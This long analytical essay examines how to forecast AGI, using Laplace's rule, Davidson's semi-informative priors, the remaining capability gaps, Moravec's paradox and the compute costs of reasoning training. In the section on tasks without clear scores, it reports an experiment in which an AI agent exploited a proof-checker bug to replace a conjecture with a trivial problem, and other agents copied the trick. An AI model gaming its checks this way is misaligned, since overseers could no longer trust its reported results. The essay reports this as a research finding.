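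An optimist could fairly object that this deadline counts the decades of slow computers and small budgets against AI. Most of the eight barriers fell after 2012, within a few years of one another. But this objection depends on what changed around 2012, which we can't learn from a count of successes.

### Which barriers get onto the list

Laplace's rule gives the same answer whatever order the successes and failures came in. That is reasonable for sunrises, but not for barriers if the easier ones tend to fall first.

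Suppose researchers face twenty problems, ten easy and ten hard. In any decade they have a 90% chance of solving each remaining easy problem and a 10% chance of solving each remaining hard one. In the first decade they solve, on average, nine easy problems and one hard one. That leaves one easy problem and nine hard ones, so in the second decade the researchers can expect to solve only 1.8 of the remaining ten, or 18%.

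Someone who applies Laplace's rule after the first decade to only the ten solved problems counts ten successes in ten trials and puts the chance of another success at 11/12, or 92%. Someone who listed all twenty problems at the start counts ten successes in twenty trials and gets 50%. The second estimate is much better because it includes the unsolved problems, but it is still far too high because the rule ignores which problems remain.

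Researchers in this example tried all twenty problems from the beginning, much as real researchers tried vision and translation in the early days of AI, and they solved the easy ones first without choosing to start with them. The example also assumes that researchers do not get better at their work. For them to solve half of the remaining problems in the second decade, their chance of solving a hard one would have to rise from 10% to about 46%. Larger budgets and better tools might achieve that, but we cannot tell from the list of solved problems whether they will.

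The list of eight barriers is retrospective. A barrier had to be famous to be included, and barriers often become famous when they fall. A list written in advance is much better evidence. Of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, AI could do about 10 by February 2023. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 11/34, or about 32%, that AI will become able to do a similar task within another six and a half years. This figure also has weaknesses, since it depends on how ambitious the survey's tasks were and language models have improved enormously since early 2023, but it is far below 90%.

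Selection can also make the record look worse than it is. If people discount each barrier once AI breaks it, saying it cannot have required intelligence, as many did with Winograd schemas, AI will never seem to break a serious one. A sceptic who lists everything AI cannot do in 2026 is also being selective, because that list excludes everything AI has already achieved, just as an optimist's list of successes excludes the failures.

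### Counting years without AGI

We can also describe the same history as an unbroken run of failures. People had been trying to build AGI since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and by 2020 they had failed for 64 years. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks what someone should believe if they know only this and how much effort went in. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

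If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial instead would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the facts would have been the same.

His solution is to replace Laplace's starting point with one based on how long ambitious projects usually take. The model has four inputs:

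- The start-time is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- A trial can be a calendar year, or a 1% increase in total research effort or in the compute of the largest training run.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1 / (N + n/v). For example, Epoch AI's explainer starts from 1/100 and adds 100 failures. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110, because more virtual successes mean more confidence in the starting estimate.

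The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson has to choose it by judgement. One guide is a list of 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that took a median of 75 years to achieve. The list has the flaw just described, since it contains only successes, so he adjusts for that and gets about 1/300 per year. Another guide is a set of notable mathematical conjectures, which nobody had picked for their difficulty. About 1 in 170 of those still open gets solved each year, though proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. His central estimate is 1/300, and he considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

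With N = 300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364 and the chance of failure is 363/364. The chance of failure is 364/365 in the year after that, and so on for the 16 years up to 2036. When we multiply the 16 chances of failure, most of the terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

The 64 years of failure had little effect on this result, since they only reduced the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed at the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

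The framework can also test the other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that far more researchers are now at work. When Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative research effort, and assumes that the number of researchers grows by 11% a year instead of a more typical 4.3%, his central estimate of the probability of success by 2036 roughly doubles to 8%. Defining trials by compute raises it to 15%. His overall estimate is also 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. On these assumptions, fast growth in effort raises the probability a lot proportionally, but success by 2036 remains unlikely.

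A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. This seems too harsh, because Davidson chooses that probability to make the chance of success over several decades plausible, and how finely he divides those decades then hardly matters. A more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the model excludes evidence about how close AGI is. If we carry the calendar-year calculation forward and assume that nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, because there are six more failures and only ten years left. AI went from GPT-3 to Olympiad gold in those six years, but the calculation doesn't include that progress. Davidson intends the result as a starting point for people to adjust.

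### When AGI needs several breakthroughs

The basic model treats AGI as one achievement that could come in any year, including 1957. In a more realistic version, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. The chance of having all of them is the product of the separate chances. Davidson also tried a version in which the achievements must come one after another.

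In Davidson's model, extra requirements make AGI by 2036 slightly more likely, rather than much less likely as we might expect. With two requirements the estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. This is because Davidson keeps the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed at about 25%. Extra requirements make early success very unlikely, so more of that 25% has to fall in later decades. The model also doesn't specify how many requirements researchers have already met, so it allows for the possibility that only one is missing.

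The answer is very different if we know that several breakthroughs are missing. The table applies Davidson's formula to three situations as of 2020, assuming one virtual success and year-long trials. In the third column, two independent breakthroughs are still missing after 64 years of attempts. In the last column, only one is missing, but nobody could start work on it before 2020.

| First-trial probability | One missing, by 2036 | Two missing, both by 2036 | One missing, work began in 2020 |
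|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 1.6% |

The last column is relevant to an objection from an academic who reviewed Davidson's report. If AGI requires a sequence of three breakthroughs, the reviewer wrote, the parameters will have to be recalculated after each one. Nobody in 1970 could test a way of giving a fluent language model a lasting memory, because no such models existed, so it makes little sense to count that year as a failed attempt at the problem. Once an earlier breakthrough makes a problem approachable, the count of failed attempts should restart at zero, and the problem may also need a different first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, restarting the count doubles the chance of success by 2036. The reviewer added that outside events, such as the election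 of a government hostile to AI research, would also change the chance of success from year to year.

Davidson knew that conditions change, but his models of several breakthroughs also make the strong assumption that the difficulty of each requirement is independent of the others. As he points out, this rules out inferring from two easy requirements that a third will probably be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares make that inference. Laplace's rule, applied to a list of barriers, assumes instead that every barrier has the same unknown probability of being broken, so each success raises the estimate for the rest.

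Some barriers to AI progress are related, but not all of them. The same kind of model learned to handle mathematics, programming and exam questions within a few years, so their difficulties were clearly related. Driving and laundry were not solved along with them. The record is therefore stronger evidence that a particular barrier, such as continual learning, will break if that barrier resembles the first group, or if language models have made it easier to work on.

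Without that information, the record shows that it is rash to call a barrier permanent, as Bar-Hillel did with translation, but we cannot use it to estimate the probability or date of the next breakthrough. Estimating a date also requires knowing how much compute the earlier successes took. By Erdil's rough figures, the field gained about one major capability for every thousandfold increase in compute, so the record describes what researchers achieved while their compute kept multiplying.

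## Do the remaining barriers differ in kind from the old ones?

Past successes are good evidence about new problems only if those problems resemble the old ones, and many researchers think the remaining barriers do not. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people for its panel on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, also describes a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough.

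Developers used one method to break most of the barriers that fell after 2020. They pretrain a large network on an enormous body of human writing, improve it with reinforcement learning, and then stop training and release it. This method requires plentiful examples or a reliable score, and the released model no longer changes. A remaining barrier would therefore differ in kind if neither plentiful examples nor a reliable score were available, or if overcoming it required a model to keep changing after release.

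The AAAI survey doesn't show whether any barrier is like that, because someone who expects AGI from a modified recipe could also have given the majority answer. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current approach, such as new kinds of memory, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new network design. They think AGI will need some evolutions but leave open whether it needs a paradigm shift.

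### Continual learning and memory

Unlike a person in a new job, a language model does not get better over months of use, because its billions of adjustable numbers stay the same after training. Developers could keep adjusting the numbers during use, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The usual workaround is to put notes or a record of earlier work into the model's context window, the text it can process at once. A window of a million tokens (word fragments) holds about 750,000 words, or about 83 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That is plenty for one project but much less than a year in a job would require. Khoja and Hiscott think the workaround gives a false impression of long-term memory and is impractical over weeks or months.

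*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, could learn old handheld video games by playing them, without instructions, demonstrations or game-specific rewards. Before any practice, an agent built on the mid-sized model Gemma-4-31B completed 40.7% of short tasks such as unlocking a door. It did slightly worse after learning to predict the effect of each button. When it invented its own exercises and trained on the attempts it considered successful, the figure fell to 22.6%, probably because it misjudged which attempts had succeeded. In the best method, the agent explored, picked out surprising events and wrote a guide based on them, but this raised the figure only to 41.5%. The first two methods were standard and the third was new. All three were applied to a model well below the frontier, so the largest companies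 may do better.

Models may also not need to change their numbers at all. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans became more capable in recent history mainly by accumulating books, tools and other records, and an AI system can save its work in the same way. A company can also train its next model on records of what the last one did. These methods might be enough to automate AI research, where new models arrive every few months, but they would be a poor substitute in a job where the lessons are confidential or hard to write down.

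Continual learning is the remaining barrier most likely to be of a new kind, because none of the eight barriers from chess to driverless cars required a system to keep improving after its training ended.

### Long, messy work without a clear score

Reinforcement learning works well only when attempts can be scored easily, quickly and correctly. The rules of chess make this possible, as do automatic tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics. Nobody can score a business plan this way, because its results take years to appear and depend on much besides the plan, and experts may disagree about whether it was any good.

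An unreliable score does the most damage when good work is rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 attempts are good, and an automatic grader misjudges 5% of both good and bad attempts. It will approve about 10 good attempts and 50 bad ones. If its mistakes are random, the model can still learn slowly, because the grader is much more likely to approve a good attempt than a bad one. But if the 50 bad attempts share something that misleads the grader, such as a confident tone, the model will learn to sound confident.

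Task length causes a separate problem. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time but almost never finishes a 1,000-step task. To finish long tasks, it has to make fewer mistakes or get better at noticing and correcting them.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil argued that tests of AI research ability use compact problems with clear measures of success, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of it. Real researchers work in large codebases with vague instructions, and Besiroglu added that they also have to judge which direction will lead to something useful years later. A person who does well on the compact problems is probably a good researcher, but Erdil thinks we can't infer this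 about an AI system, because it may lack abilities that every person has and no test measures.

Genewein and colleagues call a related difficulty the evaluation problem. Developers need quick, detailed feedback on general intelligence, including abilities beyond those of the people judging it, and nobody knows how to provide it. Without that feedback, AI progress could stall, or systems could learn to exploit flaws in their tests. Such exploitation can happen even in mathematics. In one experiment they describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some of the rest pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

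Genewein and colleagues suggest two countermeasures, using AI to create new tests and using it to help people give feedback faster. They consider it an open problem to make such tests general enough and ensure safety.

Still, the lack of an automatic score has not always stopped progress. Models learned to write fluently by predicting text, without anyone grading essays. Human judges grade the Remote Labor Index, and scores on it have also risen quickly. Practice on tasks with automatic scores therefore seems to help with at least some work that lacks them. The projects in the index come with a written brief and a finished product to judge, so they are tidier than much office work. But tasks vary in how messy they are, and models seem to be coping with messier ones.

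### Learning from few examples

Each training example changes a network's numbers only slightly, so networks usually need many examples. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, learned from 971,000 recorded human games before it practised against itself. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because people spend their early years learning how the world behaves, mostly by watching it, and so have relatively little left to learn when they start driving. He wants machines to learn in a similar way, for example by predicting the important features of what will happen next in a video rather than every pixel.

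LeCun doubts that language models can reach AGI, but Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, rejects the view that they are a dead end. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), he said he was sure that large models of this general type would be a key component of AGI. He thinks the only question is whether AGI will need other components as well.

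Language models can pick up a simple new task from a few examples in their context window, but it is hard to tell how much of this is learning, because they have already read about almost everything. Ashok and colleagues tried to separate learning from prior knowledge by comparing famous Pokémon games with two little-known fan-made ones. Leading models could recall nearly every step needed to finish the famous games, but less than 30% of the steps in the fan-made games.

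They then had an agent based on Gemini-3.6-Flash play both kinds. In Pokémon Red, it planned from the first image to leave town and trigger a meeting with a professor. This was the correct move, but a new player could not have known it. The agent soon had its first Pokémon and reached the next city. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, the player has to walk south to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon. The agent wandered around the starting town for its first 100 steps, then got stuck in a loop and never obtained one.

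A result from another set of games is more favourable to AI. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly agents could finish games, or parts of them, compared with human record holders. The agents came closest to a human record on a level of SuperTux, an open-source game based on Super Mario that models have probably read much less about than the original. The best agent took only 18% longer than the record. But it could submit a complete list of button presses, see how far it got and revise the list, up to 200 times. Like earlier chess programs, it had plenty of practice and a score that measured success exactly.

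Needing more examples may also matter less for AI than for people. A company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it can afford, so a skill that takes a thousand times as much practice may still be worth teaching. Erdil acknowledges this advantage, but it doesn't help when the examples don't exist, and he thinks many human skills have no good training data. In those cases the old methods lack the data they need, unless developers can build a realistic simulation for the model to practise in.

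### Could AI form new concepts?

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI systems that learn from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observations. If a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contained no science from Newton onward, they think it would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

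This is probably true, but no person of that period could have done it either. It took centuries of work by many people, with new instruments and experiments along the way. Hassabis has proposed a fairer version of the test. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), a system would have to derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein derived it. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a variant in which a system with knowledge up to 1901 would have to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

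In the 2025 interview, Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. AI systems have since produced major mathematical results, including the announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the best known of these answer questions people had already asked. Hassabis considers asking a good new question much harder. However, DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without studying human games, so machines can go beyond human ideas when the rules provide a perfect measure of success.

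Genewein and colleagues list two ways around the barrier. Large groups of AI systems might achieve far more than any of their members, even if each stays near human level. Alternatively, a new approach based on interactive learning might let AI form concepts directly. They treat the barrier mainly as an obstacle to surpassing human-level AI. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the highest levels of human creativity, so by that definition the barrier would also be an obstacle to AGI.

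### Perception and physical action

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of recorded movements exists for robots. Many of the models that control robots learn from examples that people record by steering a robot remotely, which is slow and expensive. A robot that practises by trial and error also wears itself out and breaks things.

Perception has improved faster than action. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On visual puzzles from a type of IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. So some apparent reasoning failures are probably failures to see the problem properly. In 2026, Ashok and colleagues similarly found that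 their agents were fairly good at using menus but often failed to walk up to an object and interact with it.

Hassabis expects robotics to take somewhat longer. In January 2026 he said AI was "still way off" matching people's control of their bodies, and in February he predicted significant breakthroughs within two to three years, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Driverless taxis show that machines can learn to see and act in the physical world, given enough years and money, which suggests that physical action is not a new kind of barrier.

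### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to make it see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by noting that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving better senses and movement, whereas abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old. We find seeing easier than chess because evolution has made us extremely good at seeing but did not equip us for chess.

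Besiroglu applies this to the remaining barriers. He told Patel that evolution has done little to improve people's ability to play chess or do advanced mathematics, because it has had little time and because these skills did not do much to help anyone survive. AI systems can therefore overtake us at them quickly, but this doesn't show that they are close to overtaking us at everything.

This argument could mean that abilities that evolved long ago are harder to build, or only that people are so good at them that it is hard to match us. In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weaken the first claim by arguing that evolutionary history is a biased sample, because nobody is around to study it on planets where intelligence never evolved.

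Suppose that intelligence requires two lucky steps, one after the other. On average, one would take 100 billion years and the other 10,000 billion, but planets stay habitable for only 5 billion. Almost no planet completes both steps in time. On the few that do, both steps happened unusually fast, taking about 1.7 billion years each on average. Scientists on such a planet would see two steps of similar length and could not tell that one was a hundred times harder. A long stretch of evolutionary time also does not show that a step was especially hard.

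Shulman and Bostrom add that some evidence is less affected by this bias. Octopuses and crows evolved complex learning separately from our ancestors, and we would be here to notice whether or not they had. This suggests that such learning can evolve without extraordinary luck, though we can't infer from it how much work engineers will need to do.

This objection does not refute the claim that people are very good at old abilities. Erdil supports that claim by noting that computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks like the web research and report writing done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work closer to human strengths, so that automating all remote work will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of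 the people now doing it.

Three tasks are weak evidence of a trend, and the pattern has another possible explanation. Computers could do arithmetic first, and engineers have had decades to make it faster, whereas Deep Research was a few months old when Erdil wrote. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on various benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, so AI's advantage at the tasks Deep Research performed in 2025 has probably grown. Erdil could reply that his claim is about the newest tasks at any given time, and those may still be slow and expensive. If so, the remaining barriers will cost more to overcome but won't necessarily require a different method.

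Moravec's paradox is also hard to use for prediction. Vision is far older than language, yet AI learned to recognize images in 2012 and to write fluently only in 2020. We can't use the paradox to predict when AI will be able to plan long-term until we settle whether that ability is old or new. Patel argued that long-term planning separates people from other animals, which would make it recent and perhaps easy for AI. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another.

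### How many gaps are left?

Khoja and Hiscott think the gaps are few and can be closed. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on their definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He cites the fast rise in nearly every weak score and the fact that several large companies are now working on continual learning.

But their list of ten abilities may be too short. It comes from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying how people's test results differ. Abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering what you were doing after an interruption, would hardly show up in those differences. Erdil and Besiroglu expect these abilities to cause trouble. A model could score 95% and still lack an ability that nobody had thought to test.

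Hassabis also lists only a few missing advances, and his forecasts for AGI have shortened. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, and he put it five to ten years away. In February he said five to eight years. By April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, although The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* shows that his list of missing advances had barely changed. In October he said two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports this forecast alongside a list of what he thinks is missing, but the list comes from another April interview.

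Hassabis can consistently name the same gaps and expect them to close sooner. He may have become more confident in the researchers and in AI's ability to help them, and Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents. But in that case the new date reflects a judgement about the speed of research and is not evidence that the gaps have become smaller. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, written after one of the earlier changes, Marcus (2026) agrees with what Hassabis said in January and says AGI will not arrive this decade.

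### The barriers of 2025, checked in late 2026

Checking whether AI can now do the things people said it could not do in 2025 is more informative than arguing about which gaps are deep. Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu contains four good examples of such claims.

| Task | Early 2025 | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a well-known Pokémon game | Claude stuck for days at a time | Several systems have finished one | Fell |
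| Booking a flight | Not reliably | Likely as a single task, doubtful as part of a whole trip | Fell in part |
| General computer use | Weak | Good at short tasks, uneven on long projects | Fell in part |
| Finishing an unfamiliar game | No | Failed at the first milestone in two fan-made games | Stands |

Pokémon was the clearest failure at the time. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent more than a month on Pokémon Red without finishing it. Erdil found this revealing because Claude could give decent advice about a cave in the game but stayed stuck there for 48 hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game later in 2025, but it took 406.5 hours and had software that read map information directly from the game's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 had still not finished Pokémon Red in January 2026, according to Tom's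 Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026).

In June 2026, Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon Rojo* reported that a newer Claude model had finished FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, on its own. Fujinuma and colleagues later had several models play Pokémon Blue from screenshots, up to the first of its eight badges. Claude Opus 5 took about four times as long as the human record and Grok 4.6 nearly twelve times as long, though an ordinary player would also be far slower than the record.

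Some of the other successes depended heavily on outside help. Jev, a small program that only chooses from a list of options, finished Pokémon Red in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 monitored its progress and rewrote the options, and the log of changes to the supporting software had 474 entries. When another developer let Jev choose the buttons itself, it never left the starting town.

Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but he didn't think it would mean much, since hardly anyone's job consists of booking flights. By then the best system still failed about a quarter of the tasks on a benchmark of simple computer use. That suggests an agent could often make a booking, but not reliably enough for more than a few people to trust it with their credit card. In October 2026, Tom's Guide still described planning and reserving a whole family vacation with minimal guidance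 as something AGI might do. Patel had argued that the rest of computer work is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do is made up of body movements, and the hard part is combining them. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI systems are learning to combine tasks but still fail on more than half of the projects.

Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could download a game released after its training, with no guides to read, and play it to the end. Models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, but Ashok and colleagues consider those much simpler than commercial games because the player can see everything that matters on the screen. Their agent never got its first Pokémon in either fan-made game. They used a smaller model than the ones that finished the famous games, so a stronger one might get further. But the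 same agent made quick progress in Pokémon Red, which has a similar design and controls. The main difference was that it had already read how to play that game.

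## Does each breakthrough make the next one easier?

In the earlier example, each of the ten barriers took a fixed amount of effort to overcome. In practice the effort changes, because solving one problem often helps researchers solve the next. A task that no laboratory could have done in 2015 may be easy today.

### What carries over

A method that solves one problem sometimes works on others. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go experts and then improved by playing against itself. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the team generalized the algorithm into AlphaZero, which also dominated at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero passed the strongest conventional chess program after about four hours of practice, though on thousands of specialized processors. It still needed the rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero (2019), learned how a game responds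 to each move, and it mastered dozens of old Atari video games as well as Go, chess and shogi.

A trained system can also be useful for later work. A company can pretrain a language model once, then train it further for many purposes. OpenAI needed only a little more training to turn a version of GPT-3 into a chatbot, which became the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) adds "unhobbling", his term for removing artificial limits on a model. The term implies that the model already has the ability, just as a hobbled horse can run once its legs are untied. Early language models, for example, had to answer a math problem with the first thing they produced. Prompting them to write out their steps, a technique called chain of thought, could help as much on math and reasoning as a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR,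 an organization that evaluates AI models, found similar gains on tasks that require many actions in a row. GPT-4 completed 5% of these tasks after pretraining alone and 20% in the version OpenAI first released. Better training, tools and supporting software raised that to nearly 40% with the same pretrained model.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in June 2024 that models still mostly could not think before answering, use a computer, work alone for days or remember anything long-term. He expected them to resemble coworkers by 2027 and guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach them to plan and correct their mistakes.

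OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, three months later, so he was right about thinking before answering. More than two years on, companies have only partly solved computer use and long projects, and models still lack lasting memory. The four limits on his list turned out to differ greatly in difficulty. Calling a limit a hobble assumes the model already has the underlying ability, and nobody has shown that for memory.

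### Was reasoning easy?

Patel made a similar argument to Besiroglu and Erdil in their 2025 interview. He said that making a pretrained model good at conversation took only about 1% more compute, and that reasoning also took roughly 1%. He had expected reasoning to be very complicated. Since it apparently wasn't, he asked why long-term agency on a computer should be any different.

Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because of what researchers had built before it. A team that wanted a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to train on tens of thousands of processors, solving new engineering problems at every tenfold increase in scale. It would also have needed tens of trillions of tokens of text and a way to run the model fast enough to train it and make it useful. Besiroglu thought agency might look fairly simple in three to five years too, but only after much more work of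 this kind.

Patel objected that people in 2015 had nothing to start from, whereas researchers now have a pretrained model. He suggested that this model was perhaps the main thing missing, and that the rest can be built on top of it. Erdil answered that people could have said the same about AlphaZero, which had also seemed very impressive. He said its method did not work very well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics.

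Patel and Besiroglu can both be right about reasoning, because Patel was describing how much the last step required and Besiroglu was describing everything that went into making that step possible. A forecast about agency depends on how much of the supporting work is already done, which we can't infer from how little the last step towards reasoning required.

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had moved towards Besiroglu's view. The idea behind the first reasoning models, training on math and coding problems with checkable answers, sounds simple, yet about a year and a half passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1. He expected computer use to be harder because no large collection of recorded computer use exists for pretraining, and because a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from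 start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices.

### What later training cost

Patel's 1% is too low for DeepSeek-R1, the early reasoning model with the most public information. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) cites an estimate by Erdil that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. Patel's figure fits two other models better. Reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But before that stage, both were trained on worked solutions from other companies' reasoning models. Their reinforcement learning took so little compute partly because those companies had already paid for the expensive training.

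Even at 20%, the first step took little compute for the improvement it produced. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large improvement over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to a lot more training compute. The 20% leaves out failed experiments, though, which Epoch AI thinks may have used far more compute than the final training run. This supports Besiroglu, since discovering a method can take much more compute than using it.

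The later steps required much more compute. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only reasoning training. A tenfold increase adds little to total training compute only when the starting amount is small. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. If it takes 20% as much, the same increase makes the total 2.5 times as large, and if the two stages use equal amounts, 5.5 times.

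Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time of the prediction.

Figures from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, are consistent with this. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining did. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If pretraining accounts for the other 15%, the later stages used almost six times as much compute as pretraining.

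| Model | Released | Later training compared with pretraining | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 20% | Reinforcement learning only |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | Under 1% | Also learned from R1's solutions |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | Under 0.01% | Also learned from o3-mini's solutions |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Coding model |
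| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Almost 600% | Coding model, includes other kinds of training |

Cursor published these numbers about its own products, and it built Composer 2.5 on an open model that another company had pretrained. A company that starts from a pretrained model will spend most of its budget on the later stages of training. The largest AI companies may spend a smaller share on those stages, but they disclose much less.

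A growing share also does not prove that progress became harder. Cursor says its model kept improving with more training, especially on challenging tasks, so it had a good reason to train more. But anyone who expects agency to take another 1% is extrapolating from the period when the share was smallest.

### Why the starting point matters

In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If it solves only 1 in 10,000, the chance drops to 1%, and it needs a hundred times as many attempts, on average, for each success. Better pretraining can therefore make later training practical even if the model is still bad at the task.

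This probably explains what happened with AlphaZero and mathematics. When a program plays Go against a copy of itself, one of them wins every game, so even a beginner gets useful feedback. A program that puts proof steps together at random almost never proves anything, but language models could propose steps that were sometimes right. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model. Together with a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. So Erdil was right that the method did not carry over at first, but it did once language models, a separate breakthrough, provided a starting point.

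*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) directly tests how pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other by varying how a given compute budget is split between them. When the budget was small, spending nearly all of it on pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for weak pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

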